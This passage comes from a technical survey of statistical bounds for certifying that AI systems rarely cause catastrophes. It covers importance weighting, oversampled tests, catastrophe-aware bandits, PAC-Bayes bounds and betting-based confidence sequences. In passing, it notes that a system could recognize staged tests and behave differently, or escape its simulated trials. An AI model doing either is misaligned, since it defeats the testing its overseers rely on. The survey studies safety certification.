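and the corrected empirical risk is the average of w(x) times the loss. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expectation is the true risk. Each case contributes Q(x) × w(x) × loss to the expectation, and the Q(x) cancels to leave P(x) × loss. The cancellation requires Q(x) to be positive wherever the loss is. If the sample can never contain some harmful case, the estimate omits it and gives no sign of having done so.

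Importance weights average 1 over the distribution the sample is drawn from, but individual weights can be very large. If the largest weight is M, a loss between 0 and 1 becomes a weighted loss between 0 and M, and the margin in Hoeffding's bound becomes M times as large.

In 2010, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the bound does not have to depend so heavily on M. They use the second moment of the weights,

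d₂ = E[w²],

with the expectation taken over the sample's source. Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when P and Q are identical, in which case d₂ is 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the weighted loss has a second moment of at most d₂, so its variance is at most d₂ as well. Inserting this into Bernstein's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

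risk ≤ weighted empirical risk + √(2d₂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100,000 conversations, one in 10,000 of them in Icelandic, and then deploys it where one in 100 is in Icelandic. Icelandic conversations have a weight of 100 and the others about 0.99. The largest weight, M, is therefore 100, but the second moment of the weights, d₂, is only 1.98. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.39, and the bound that uses the second moment gives 0.013. If the loss can reach B instead of 1, both margins are multiplied by B.

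Cortes and colleagues also prove that any bound that holds with high enough confidence must depend on d₂. If the class contains a model that is always wrong, and M is not too large for the sample, then some model's weighted average is off by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. The guaranteed probability is only about 0.1%, so the result applies to bounds that hold with more than about 99.9% confidence.

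### When the weights have no maximum

M is often infinite. For example, if the sample and deployment both follow normal distributions and the deployment distribution is even slightly wider, the weights grow without limit far from the centre. Their second moment is still finite as long as the sample's standard deviation is more than about 71% of the deployment distribution's.

Cortes and colleagues tested this with a simple classification problem whose data came from bell-shaped clusters. When the clusters in the sample had 75% of the spread of those in deployment, the weighted method learned quickly. When they had 30%, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases, no better than guessing. When the sample is this narrow, a few extreme cases have enormous weights and almost entirely determine which model is chosen.

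For unbounded weights with a finite d₂, the paper proves a bound that shrinks as n^(−3/8), slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. The later paper on unbounded losses by Cortes and colleagues gives full proofs of the kind of theorem this bound relies on, because the earlier published proofs seemed incomplete or wrong.

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, use a cruder tool that also needs only the second moment. It is a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's inequality, and for a function that never exceeds F in size its margin is

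F √((1 − δ)d₂/(δn)).

For the chatbot this is 0.019, compared with 0.013 above, and it would stay at 0.019 if M were infinite. Like Chebyshev's inequality, the bound grows quickly as the required confidence rises. The formula also implies that n weighted cases give about as much information as n/d₂ cases from deployment itself. Statisticians call n/d₂ the effective sample size, and for the chatbot it is about 50,000.

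A common remedy for large weights is to cap them at an arbitrary value. In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping changed nothing until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating w.

### Weights that multiply over many steps

Reinforcement learning produces some of the largest weights. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would do, using only records from an old one. The weight of a recorded episode is the product of one ratio per step, the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million.

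In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh compared lower limits for a new policy's performance. One test used 100,000 recorded episodes of the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The policy's performance was about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower limit of about −5.8 million, and Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound gave about −130,000. Thomas and his colleagues extended the empirical Bernstein bound by cutting off large weighted scores, and their inequality gave 0.145.

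Cutting off the largest scores is valid here because scores are never negative, so this can only lower the average. A lower bound on the reduced average is therefore also a lower bound on the true average. A safety claim requires an upper bound on losses, and the same step is invalid there because capping a loss of 1,000,000 at 100 hides the large loss the tester is looking for.

Also in 2015, Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims applied sample variance penalization to this kind of data. Their method learns from a log of past decisions that records an outcome only for the action the old system took, and it adds a penalty for the variance of the capped, weighted losses. They tested it on logs made from four standard classification data sets, and it did better with the penalty than without it. Metelli and colleagues explain that some such penalty is necessary because a learner that maximizes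 only the weighted average will shift as much probability as it can onto the best outcome in the log, where the estimate is least reliable.

#### Weights that the learner chooses

In active learning, the weights come from the learner's own choices. The learner sees many unlabelled cases and requests labels for only some of them. If it has a 1/50 chance of requesting a case's label and does request it, the case gets a weight of 50. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) bound the error of the resulting average, even though each probability may depend on earlier labels.

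For a function between −1 and 1, their margin is

√(2Rt/n) + √(2t/n) + Rt/(3n),

where R is the largest weight among the cases that matter for the average and t depends on the confidence level. The largest weight that could have occurred in theory affects only t, and very weakly. At 95% confidence, raising it from 100 to 1,000,000 raises t from 11.9 to 13.6. So a learner pays for the weights it actually uses. This doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because the learner knows its own weights and a tester doesn't know whether an unseen catastrophe is possible.

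### Sampling catastrophes more often

So far the weights have made the range larger. If a tester makes catastrophic situations more frequent in the test than in deployment, those situations get weights below 1 and the range shrinks.

Suppose every input that can lead to a catastrophe is at least K times as likely in the test as in deployment. Its weight is then at most 1/K, and the weighted cost of a catastrophe is at most B/K. The failure-free limit becomes

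B ln(1/δ)/(Kn).

The formula follows because a system with catastrophe probability p in deployment has a catastrophe probability of at least Kp in the test. In the worked example, the tester has to rule out every p above 10⁻⁷. With K = 10,000, a system with such a p would fail on average at least once per 1,000 test episodes, so about 3,000 episodes without a failure are enough to rule it out.

| Oversampling factor K | Hoeffding, episodes | Failure-free episodes | Largest share of deployment that the tester can oversample |
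|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁷ | all of it |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 300,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 | 29 | 1 in a million |

The last column shows what the tester has to know. Probabilities in the test add up to at most 1, so inputs that are all 10,000 times as likely in the test as in deployment can make up at most 1 in 10,000 of deployment. To use K = 10,000, the tester must be sure that the rest, at least 99.99% of deployment, contains no catastrophes. The test episodes provide no evidence for this, so the tester has to rely on an understanding of how the system works. Checking it by sampling would again take about 30 million episodes.

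The condition can be relaxed a little. About 6,000 episodes are enough if at least half of the catastrophe probability lies in the oversampled region, and about 30,000 if at least a tenth does. But the tester still has to justify that fraction for the particular system. Suppose a warehouse robot's only known danger is to people lying on the floor, and someone is lying there in one episode in 100,000. Testing the robot with a person-sized dummy on the floor every time takes about 300 episodes. If the robot also drops loads on people who are standing up, all 300 episodes can go perfectly without revealing it.

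The oversampled test must also change only how often each input occurs, so the calculation fails if the system recognizes the staged situations and behaves differently in them. Estimating the ordinary losses still requires a small separate sample from deployment.

#### Hedging against a bad guess

A tester who is unsure where the failures are can mix the two kinds of sampling. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated control systems in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They search for starting conditions that lead to failure, fit a region around them, and draw a share α of the test cases from that region and the rest from the usual distribution. Every starting condition keeps at least 1 − α of its usual probability, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Their guarantee is Maurer and Pontil's bound with this maximum as the range.

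One of their systems is a simulated quadrotor, a small drone that has to stay within a band of heights. With α = 0.15, a million simulations and an allowed one-in-a-million chance of the limit being wrong, their upper limit on the drone's failure rate was 1.38%. The exact binomial bound without oversampling was 1.43%, and the estimate of the true rate from a reference run of 100 million simulations was about 1.37%. The fitted region missed some of the failures, but the limit remained valid because 85% of the cases were drawn in the usual way.

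On a simulated cruise control system with a failure rate of about 0.85%, their margin shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial bound. In a large enough sample, the 1/√n term would dominate their margin too, because the weighted losses still vary.

These failure rates are around one in a hundred, so the search had plenty of failures to learn from. For a catastrophe that nobody has seen, the hedge protects the tester from a false claim but doesn't reduce the testing needed. With α = 0.15, a failure-free test in the worked example takes 35 million episodes if the tester assumes nothing about the guessed region, compared with 30 million without a guess.

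### A bandit model with catastrophes

*Learning with catastrophes* (2016), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, set out a general model of learning when some failures are unacceptable. A later Alignment Forum post, *Online Learning 2*, turned an idea of Jessica Taylor's into a bandit problem and gave a theorem in which the required sample size does not depend on how severe a catastrophe is.

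The learner has to choose one of k arms, which here are complete ways of behaving. On an input x, arm i earns a reward R(x, i) between 0 and b and causes a catastrophe with probability C(x, i). The payoff is

R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ,

where τ is a very small number called the risk tolerance. A certain catastrophe costs 1/τ, so 1/τ plays the role of B. During an exploration phase the learner may try dangerous arms, because the trials are simulated or because people only inspect the proposed actions. It then has to deploy one arm whose expected payoff is within ε of the best.

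A standard method for such problems, Median Elimination, tries all the remaining arms repeatedly and drops the worse half each time. It needs a number of trials proportional to

k (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

This is Hoeffding's sample size with a range of b + 1/τ.

#### The capped payoff

The post assumes that the learner has a guess about where each arm is dangerous. Let qᵢ be the true risk distribution of arm i, which is the distribution of inputs given that the arm has caused a catastrophe. The learner's guess, q̂ᵢ, contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input at least 1/a of its probability under qᵢ, for a known constant a.

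In each trial the learner draws one input x from deployment to measure the reward, and another, x′, from the guess to measure the danger. It then calculates a surrogate payoff,

R(x, i) − min{ (ε + b)a, p(x′)C(x′, i)/(q̂ᵢ(x′)τ) },

where p(x′) is the probability of x′ in deployment. The second quantity in the braces is the catastrophe cost multiplied by an importance weight. The first is a cap, which limits the range of the surrogate payoff to b + a(ε + b). The sample size is now proportional to

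k (b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

and τ no longer appears in it.

Capping a loss is normally unsafe, as with the off-policy scores, but it is safe here because of a further assumption that at least one arm never causes a catastrophe. That arm has a surrogate payoff of at least zero. If another arm's expected catastrophe cost in deployment is ε + b or more, the grain of truth ensures that its expected cost in the surrogate is also at least ε + b, even with the cap. Its reward is at most b, so its surrogate payoff is −ε or less, and it is not within ε of the best arm. For any arm with a smaller expected cost, the weighted cost never reaches the cap, so the surrogate payoff has the same expectation as the true one. Any arm within ε of the best on the surrogate therefore has the same expected payoff in deployment.

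For a single arm with b = 1, 1/τ = 1,000,000 and a = 10, the range falls from a million to 12. At the usual ε and δ, the sample size Hoeffding's inequality requires falls from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to about 22,000.

#### Linear or quadratic in a

A commenter pointed out that a simpler method seems to give the same conclusion, trying an arm repeatedly on inputs from the guess and checking that nothing goes wrong. The sample size would then grow in proportion to a, rather than a² as in the theorem. Someone agreed in a reply that the square was almost certainly unnecessary.

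The arithmetic supports the commenter. If each input either always or never leads to a catastrophe, a dangerous arm fails on at least 1/a of the inputs drawn from the guess, however rare its catastrophes are in deployment. About a ln(1/δ) trials without a failure therefore rule it out at the chosen confidence. For a = 1,000 this is 3,000 trials, compared with about 180 million using the theorem's range. However, this simple method is for finding arms that never fail, while the post's goal is to allow a trade-off between reward and a small risk.

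The reply suggested keeping the trade-off and removing the square by showing that a good arm's weighted costs are sub-Gaussian because their mean is low. This would probably not be enough, because rarity reduces the variance proxy only by a logarithmic factor, as with the catastrophe loss. Bounding the variance works better. For a = 1,000, costs that never exceed 1,100 and average at most 1.1 have a second moment of at most 1,210. Bernstein's inequality then needs about 750,000 trials, which grows roughly in proportion to a.

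Even a guess with a large a can require the learner to know a lot. When catastrophes have a probability of 10⁻⁷, a guess with a = 1,000 makes every catastrophic input at least 10,000 times as likely as in deployment. For the same a, this factor grows as catastrophes become rarer, because a compares the guess only with the distribution of catastrophic inputs. According to the post itself, finding a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every input may be very difficult. The learner also has to know the distribution of inputs in deployment, and the method fails if a capable system can escape from its simulated trials.

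#### Learning without a separate test phase

The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, drops the separate exploration phase and the fixed source of inputs. An adversary chooses the rewards and risks at every step, and the learner randomly decides whether each step is a safe trial or real deployment. The regret of the standard algorithm for this setting, meaning its shortfall against the best single arm, grows in proportion to 1/τ, which the post puts at around 10²⁰. The learner again caps the penalty. It also needs overestimates of how often each arm needs checking, with a total that exceeds the ideal by at most a constant factor.

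Over T steps, both the regret and the number of trials then grow as T^(5/6) for any τ. Ignoring constants, a million steps would include 100,000 trials. The post presents this as a proof of concept with loose bounds. It also questions the assumption that some arm is always safe, since a self-driving car, unlike many other AI systems, can't avoid accidents just by doing nothing.

Later work has changed the objective itself. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explains that nearly all research on sequential decisions assumes an agent can recover from any error, which lets the agent ignore risk and try everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) defines the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. This objective needs no cost B, because each payoff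 lies between 0 and 1.

Their agent may ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. They prove that in general an algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall towards zero if the agent can transfer what it learns between similar inputs and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes.

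## 2016–2026: PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses

The union bound adds a penalty that grows with the number of models training could have chosen. In PAC-Bayes bounds, the penalty instead grows with how far training moved from a distribution over models fixed in advance. David McAllester published the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999 for bounded losses, and later researchers replaced boundedness with other assumptions. For a rare catastrophe, those assumptions already imply most of the safety claim.

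### Prior, posterior and divergence

Before seeing the sample, the developer chooses a prior π, a probability distribution over models. After training, the developer has a posterior ρ, a second distribution that may depend on the sample in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound limits the average risk of models drawn at random from ρ.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

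KL(ρ‖π) = the average over ρ of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)),

where h stands for a model. It is zero if training changes nothing. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, warn that the guarantee becomes useless if the prior gives no weight to a model that training might return, however rarely.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to every model in the class H of models that 10⁶ bits can describe. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model, its divergence from the prior is ln|H|, or about 693,000, the same as in the union bound. If one model in a thousand does as well as that one and the posterior spreads its weight evenly over those, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

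For losses between 0 and B, McAllester's bound in its modern form holds for every posterior at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

average risk ≤ average empirical risk + B √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

The range multiplies the whole margin, as in Hoeffding's inequality. In the worked example, with a million episodes and a posterior equal to the prior, the margin is about 2,300, compared with 1,224 from Hoeffding's inequality. McAllester's 1999 version, which Wang and Yang (2026) restate in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, would give about 4,800.

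### Where the proof uses the range

The proof first replaces the posterior with the prior. For any function φ of the model,

average of φ over ρ ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(average of exp(φ) over π).

A posterior can make the average of φ large only by concentrating on models where φ is large, which increases the divergence.

The proof then sets φ to λn(R − R̂), where R is a model's risk, R̂ its empirical risk and λ a positive number. By Markov's inequality, the prior average of exp(φ) exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, the expectation over samples can be worked out separately for each fixed model. The result is a theorem from 2016, which Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, credit to Pierre Alquier and colleagues and to Pascal Germain and colleagues:

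average risk ≤ average empirical risk + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln A)/(λn),

where A is the expectation of exp(λn(R − R̂)) over both the prior and the sample.

The argument so far doesn't require a bounded loss. The range B enters only when Hoeffding's lemma bounds A by exp(nλ²B²/8), which adds λB²/8 to the generalization bound. Any other upper bound on A also gives a valid generalization bound.

The theorem requires the developer to fix λ before seeing the data, but the best λ depends on the divergence, which depends on the data. Around 2020, two groups overlooked this when they extended McAllester's bound to sub-Gaussian losses and chose the best λ after the fact. Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out the mistake in 2021, and *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) also describes it.

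Even with a bounded loss, PAC-Bayes bounds can avoid the factor of B² if the sample contains no catastrophe. A bound by John Langford and Matthias Seeger uses the kl divergence in place of the squared gap, which in this case limits the catastrophe part of the risk to about B(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. If the posterior equals the prior, this bound requires 130 million episodes in the worked example. Olivier Catoni's 2007 bound removes the 2√n if the developer fixes λ in advance. If λ is very large and the posterior again equals the prior, it matches the failure-free limit, which requires 30 million episodes. But with λ that large, a single catastrophe in the sample makes the bound vacuous.

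### What researchers put in place of the range

#### Early conditions and truncation

Catoni's 2004 bounds covered sub-exponential losses, but only for squared-error regression with bounded predictions. In 2006 Alquier proposed capping the loss at some level a. An ordinary bound then covers the capped loss, and adding the expected excess above a gives a bound on the full expected loss.

If the cut a is 1 in the worked example, a few hundred episodes are enough to bound the part of the loss below it. The expected excess above the cut is then almost exactly the 0.01 that catastrophes add to the risk, so the developer has to supply the quantity that was unknown to begin with.

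#### Sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma losses

Germain and colleagues assumed in 2016 that the loss is sub-Gaussian or sub-gamma. In the sub-Gaussian case, the term λB²/8 becomes λσ²/2, where σ² is the variance proxy. In the sub-gamma case, it becomes λσ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for some scale c, and λ must be below 1/c. Bernstein's lemma shows that any loss with range B satisfies the sub-gamma condition with c = B/3.

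The developer must know σ², and c if there is one, for all the models the prior covers. A safety claim needs the condition in only one direction, as with Maurer's inequality, and the definition used by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues requires only that direction. For the catastrophe loss, the one-sided proxy is pB², or 10,000, while the two-sided proxy is 2.7 × 10¹⁰.

With σ² = 10,000 and the best λ, the worked example needs six million episodes, as it does with Maurer's one-sided inequality. If the developer sets λ to 1/√n instead, it needs 2.5 billion.

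#### A range for each model

Maxime Haddouche and colleagues allowed the largest loss to depend on the model. In regression with inputs of limited size, for example, a model with small weights cannot make very large predictions. If K(h) is the range of the loss for model h, then ln A is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(nλ²K(h)²/8) over the prior. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) use the same approach in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*.

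The developer must be able to calculate each model's worst loss from its parameters. Suppose only one model in a million under the prior can cause a catastrophe, and the posterior equals the prior. The required sample falls from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes under Hoeffding's bound to 1.0 × 10¹³, so the rarity of dangerous models again reduces the sample by only a logarithmic factor. A developer who knew which models were dangerous would do better to remove them.

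#### Second and higher moments

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) requires only a number M that no model's expected squared loss exceeds. Its bound adds

(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + λM/2

to the average empirical risk. This is Maurer's inequality carried over to PAC-Bayes. With M = 10,000 in the worked example, each unit of divergence costs two million more episodes.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) use Alquier's truncation in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*. Their bound shrinks as 1/√n if the developer can limit only the second moment, and the rate approaches 1/n as the order of the known moment grows. Eshima and colleagues also use moments, but they replace the prior with Rademacher complexity, and their moment limit must hold for every model in the class.

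#### Removing the choice of λ

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found a general way to choose λ after seeing the data. They round the divergence up to a whole number k from 1 to n, since the bound is useless if the divergence exceeds n. For each k, the best λ doesn't depend on anything random, so the developer can work it out in advance. A union bound over the n values of k adds only ln n.

With a one-sided proxy of 10,000 and a posterior equal to the prior, this bound requires 43 million episodes. A variant that multiplies the divergence by 1.1 and replaces ln n with a constant requires 17 million. The version for a known second moment, which also uses the observed squared losses, requires 83 million.

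Casado and colleagues optimize λ exactly, also with a penalty of about ln n. Their bound allows each model its own limit on the exponential moment and averages these limits over the posterior. A single limit for the whole class would have to allow for the worst model, and models in one class can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the variance of the log-loss was 2.21 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 3.58 for one trained without it and 12.6 for one trained on shuffled labels.

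The developer still has to know each model's limit. Casado and colleagues derive some limits from the size of a network's weights or from how sharply its loss changes with the input. Neither approach detects a catastrophe that depends on events outside the model.

The table gives the episodes needed for the catastrophe part of the loss when the posterior equals the prior.

| Bound | What the developer must know in advance | Episodes for a margin of 0.1 |
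|---|---|---|
| McAllester | range | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ |
| Range for each model | that one model in a million has range B | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
| Second moment, best fixed λ | M = 10,000 | 6.0 × 10⁶ |
| Second moment, λ chosen afterwards | M = 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁷ |
| One-sided sub-Gaussian, λ chosen afterwards | σ² = 10,000 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Langford and Seeger, failure-free sample | range | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Failure-free limit | range | 3.0 × 10⁷ |

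### What the assumptions imply about catastrophes

The rows that need fewer episodes than the failure-free limit all assume a small second moment or a small proxy. Like a known variance in Bernstein's inequality, this assumption already limits what catastrophes can add to the risk, in this case to M/B. With M = 10,000, that limit is 0.01. Six million episodes then establish a limit of 0.1, which is ten times weaker than the one the developer assumed at the start.

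Choosing a different M does not help. If M is at most Bε, which is 100,000 here, the assumption alone proves the claim. If M is larger, the bound requires more than 2B ln(1/δ)/ε episodes, or 60 million. That is twice as many as the failure-free limit requires, and the failure-free limit doesn't use M.

*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) uses a weaker condition, and the same problem becomes more obvious. The expectation of exp(γ(E[X] − X)) must be at most exp(γ²K) for a constant K, and only for γ in a chosen interval. Applied to the loss of a single episode at γ = 1, the catastrophe loss satisfies this with K = 0.01, and the resulting bound needs 34 episodes. Those episodes provide almost no evidence about an event with probability 10⁻⁸. The bound accounts for catastrophes through K, which equals the amount they add to the risk.

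Two-sided exponential conditions limit the probability of large losses even more. If the expectation of exp(sX) is at most 2, the probability of a loss of B or more is at most 2 exp(−sB). With s = 1, which suits losses of ordinary size, a loss of a million has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For that loss to have probability p = 10⁻⁸, s would have to be at most about 1/52,000.

As with tail norms, the justification for these conditions has to come from outside the sample. Wang and Yang, for example, assume sub-exponential losses to study how networks fit noisy data, and measurements of the noise could justify that assumption.

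#### From an average over models to one model

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average risk over a distribution of models. Like Wu and colleagues' bound on the average over training runs, it can be low even if some models are dangerous. A bound of 0.1 allows one model in a hundred to have a risk of nearly 10. Single-draw bounds, which Catoni also studied, limit the risk of the model actually drawn.

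Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead bound the risk of the model at the centre of the posterior, which adds a penalty to the bound. Their theorem requires a loss whose slope is limited and changes gradually, so it does not cover a loss that jumps from 0 to 1,000,000.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The theorems above require the sample size n to be fixed in advance. In 2023, several groups proved versions that hold for all sample sizes at once, so a tester can look at the data after every case and stop at any time. These versions need the same assumptions about the loss.

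Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that any bound for a fixed sample size can be made to hold for all sample sizes at once by giving sample size n the failure probability 6δ/(π²n²), because these probabilities add up to δ. Doing this to the failure-free limit raises the requirement from 30 million episodes to 430 million. The version of the Langford–Seeger bound that Jang and colleagues proved in 2023 also holds for all sample sizes at once, but it needs only about 129 million episodes, practically the same as the fixed-n version.

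A tester who makes a claim only if no catastrophe has occurred does not need the conversion. If a system's catastrophe probability is p, the failure-free limit falls below p only once the run without catastrophes reaches a certain length, and the chance of a run that long is at most δ. The conversion's extra episodes allow a tester to continue after a catastrophe.

### Language models and a ceiling made by smoothing

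Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It has no maximum, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers compare bounds with the loss from giving every token the same probability. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that loss is 15.62 bits.

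In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues put a ceiling on the loss by smoothing the model's predictions. The smoothed model averages the original prediction, with weight 1 − α, and a uniform distribution over the V tokens, with weight α. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). With α = 0.01 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the ceiling is about 22 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.015 bits.

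This works because cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, which the developer can change. The loss from a catastrophe depends on what happens in the world, so mixing one per cent of random actions into a system's behaviour would not reduce it.

Lotfi and colleagues also compressed their models, which keeps the penalty small, and obtained the first bounds for large language models that were better than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) argues that such bounds may not hold for the original models. It gives the example of a LLaMA-2 bound that covers a version storing each parameter in 2 bits, not the model people use.

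Work since then has mostly reduced the penalty for complexity. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the case where developers keep the model fixed and search for a good prompt. The difficulty is the enormous number of possible prompts. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a uniform prior over prompts of 100 tokens gives any single prompt a divergence of about 1,080 nats. For a zero-one loss and 1,000 examples, McAllester's margin is then 0.74. A prior that favours natural text, and encodes the chosen prompt at 2 bits per token, would reduce the margin to 0.27.

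*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the internal features a model uses rather than by its number of parameters. The table shows the paper's results in bits per token.

| Model | Loss from guessing | Observed loss | Bound, 32,000 calibration samples | Bound, 200,000 calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 |
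| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 6.43 | 15.42 | 13.60 |

The larger model has the better bound at both sample sizes. But a loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, while GPT-2's observed loss is equivalent to choosing among about 165. Zhu and colleagues' bounds for accuracy, which has a range of 1, are far tighter.

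## 2018–2026: Confidence bounds for the mean built from betting

A tester can treat a claim about risk as an offer to bet. Suppose someone claims that a system's average loss is 0.1. A gambler who thinks the average is lower bets on each episode that the loss will be below 0.1. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, no strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

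Harrie Hendriks explored bounds of this kind in an unpublished 2018 preprint. Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed them independently and in much more detail in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, a 2020 preprint published in a journal in 2024. In the worked example, betting reaches the failure-free limit of 30 million episodes. With a more cautious stake, the tester can also continue testing after a catastrophe.

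### The capital process

Take a candidate value m for the risk. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each episode, picks a stake λ that is zero or positive. If the episode's loss turns out to be X, the capital changes by the factor

1 + λ(m − X).

The gambler's wealth grows when a loss is below m and shrinks when it is above m. Each stake may depend only on earlier losses. The capital process is the running product of the factors by which the losses multiply the gambler's wealth.

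Whatever the stake, the factor has expectation 1 if the risk is exactly m and at most 1 if the risk is higher, so the gambler can't expect to gain. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that if such a gambler's capital never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a gambler who turns 1 into 20 can therefore reject m, and every higher risk, at 95% confidence.

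To get an upper limit on the risk, the tester plays one such game for each candidate value m on the same data and reports the lowest m that the gambler refutes. This needs no union bound, because the limit is too low only if the gambler refutes the true risk.

Hoeffding's proof uses Markov's inequality, which covers one sample size that the tester chose in advance. Ville's inequality covers the whole course of the test, so the capital process gives a confidence sequence, which is a limit after every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ that all the limits hold.

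Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if the tester checks the data repeatedly and can stop at any point. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies software that simulates a system to estimate how likely it is to reach some goal. Most earlier methods calculated an interval, collected more data if it was too wide, and calculated again with the full δ each time. Kueffner and colleagues show that a tester who chooses when to stop can be certain to end on an ordinary interval that excludes the true value. Their own software uses confidence sequences, along with other improvements, and needs on average a fiftieth of the samples. They add that without a lower limit on the probabilities of transitions between states, no finite sample can rule out a transition it doesn't contain.

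The exponential in Hoeffding's proof is also a gambler's capital, but the odds are slightly unfavourable because each bet multiplies the capital by a factor whose expected value is usually below 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remove this disadvantage by making the game exactly fair. They also prove that every fair game about the mean of a bounded loss has the form above, so the only choice left is how much to stake.

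The cases don't have to be independent. Each loss must have the same expectation given everything that came before, but its distribution may change. The guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each stake before picking the distribution of the next loss, as long as the expectation stays the same.

### How the range limits the stake

Ville's inequality requires a capital that can't go negative. The worst case is a catastrophe, when X = B and the factor is 1 − λ(B − m). The stake can therefore be at most

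λ = 1/(B − m).

In the worked example, with m = 0.1, the largest allowed bet is about one millionth, so an episode without any loss raises the capital by at most about one part in ten million. If B were 1, the same episode could raise it by 11%.

With the largest stake, each episode with zero loss multiplies the capital by 1 + m/(B − m) = B/(B − m). After n such episodes the gambler has refuted m if

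(B/(B − m))ⁿ ≥ 1/δ, which is the same as m ≥ B(1 − δ^(1/n)).

This is the failure-free limit, so betting needs 3.0 × 10⁷ episodes in the worked example. The earlier proof that no valid method can do better also applies to betting.

The calculation changes slightly when the tester draws cases without repetition from a fixed library. If the whole library averages m, the average of the unseen cases rises with every harmless draw, and the gambler bets against this rising value. If 500 cases from a library of 1,000 produce no failure, the gambler can rule out 5 or more failures in the library, a rate of 0.5% or more. The limit after 500 independent draws with no failures is 0.6%.

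### Betting less than everything

At the largest stake, the tester bets all the capital, so one catastrophe permanently reduces it to zero. Any limit reached before the catastrophe remains valid, but further testing can't improve it. If the catastrophe comes after 20 million episodes, the limit stays at 0.15.

A gambler who stakes a fraction c of the largest amount keeps a share 1 − c of the capital after a catastrophe, but the capital grows more slowly in episodes without one. One can also divide the starting capital evenly among gamblers with every stake from zero to the largest. Their combined capital is still a fair game, and after a catastrophe the cautious gamblers have most of their money left. The table shows how many millions of episodes are needed to show that catastrophes add at most 0.1 to the risk in the worked example.

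| Stake | No catastrophe | One catastrophe | Two catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest allowed | 30.0 | never | never |
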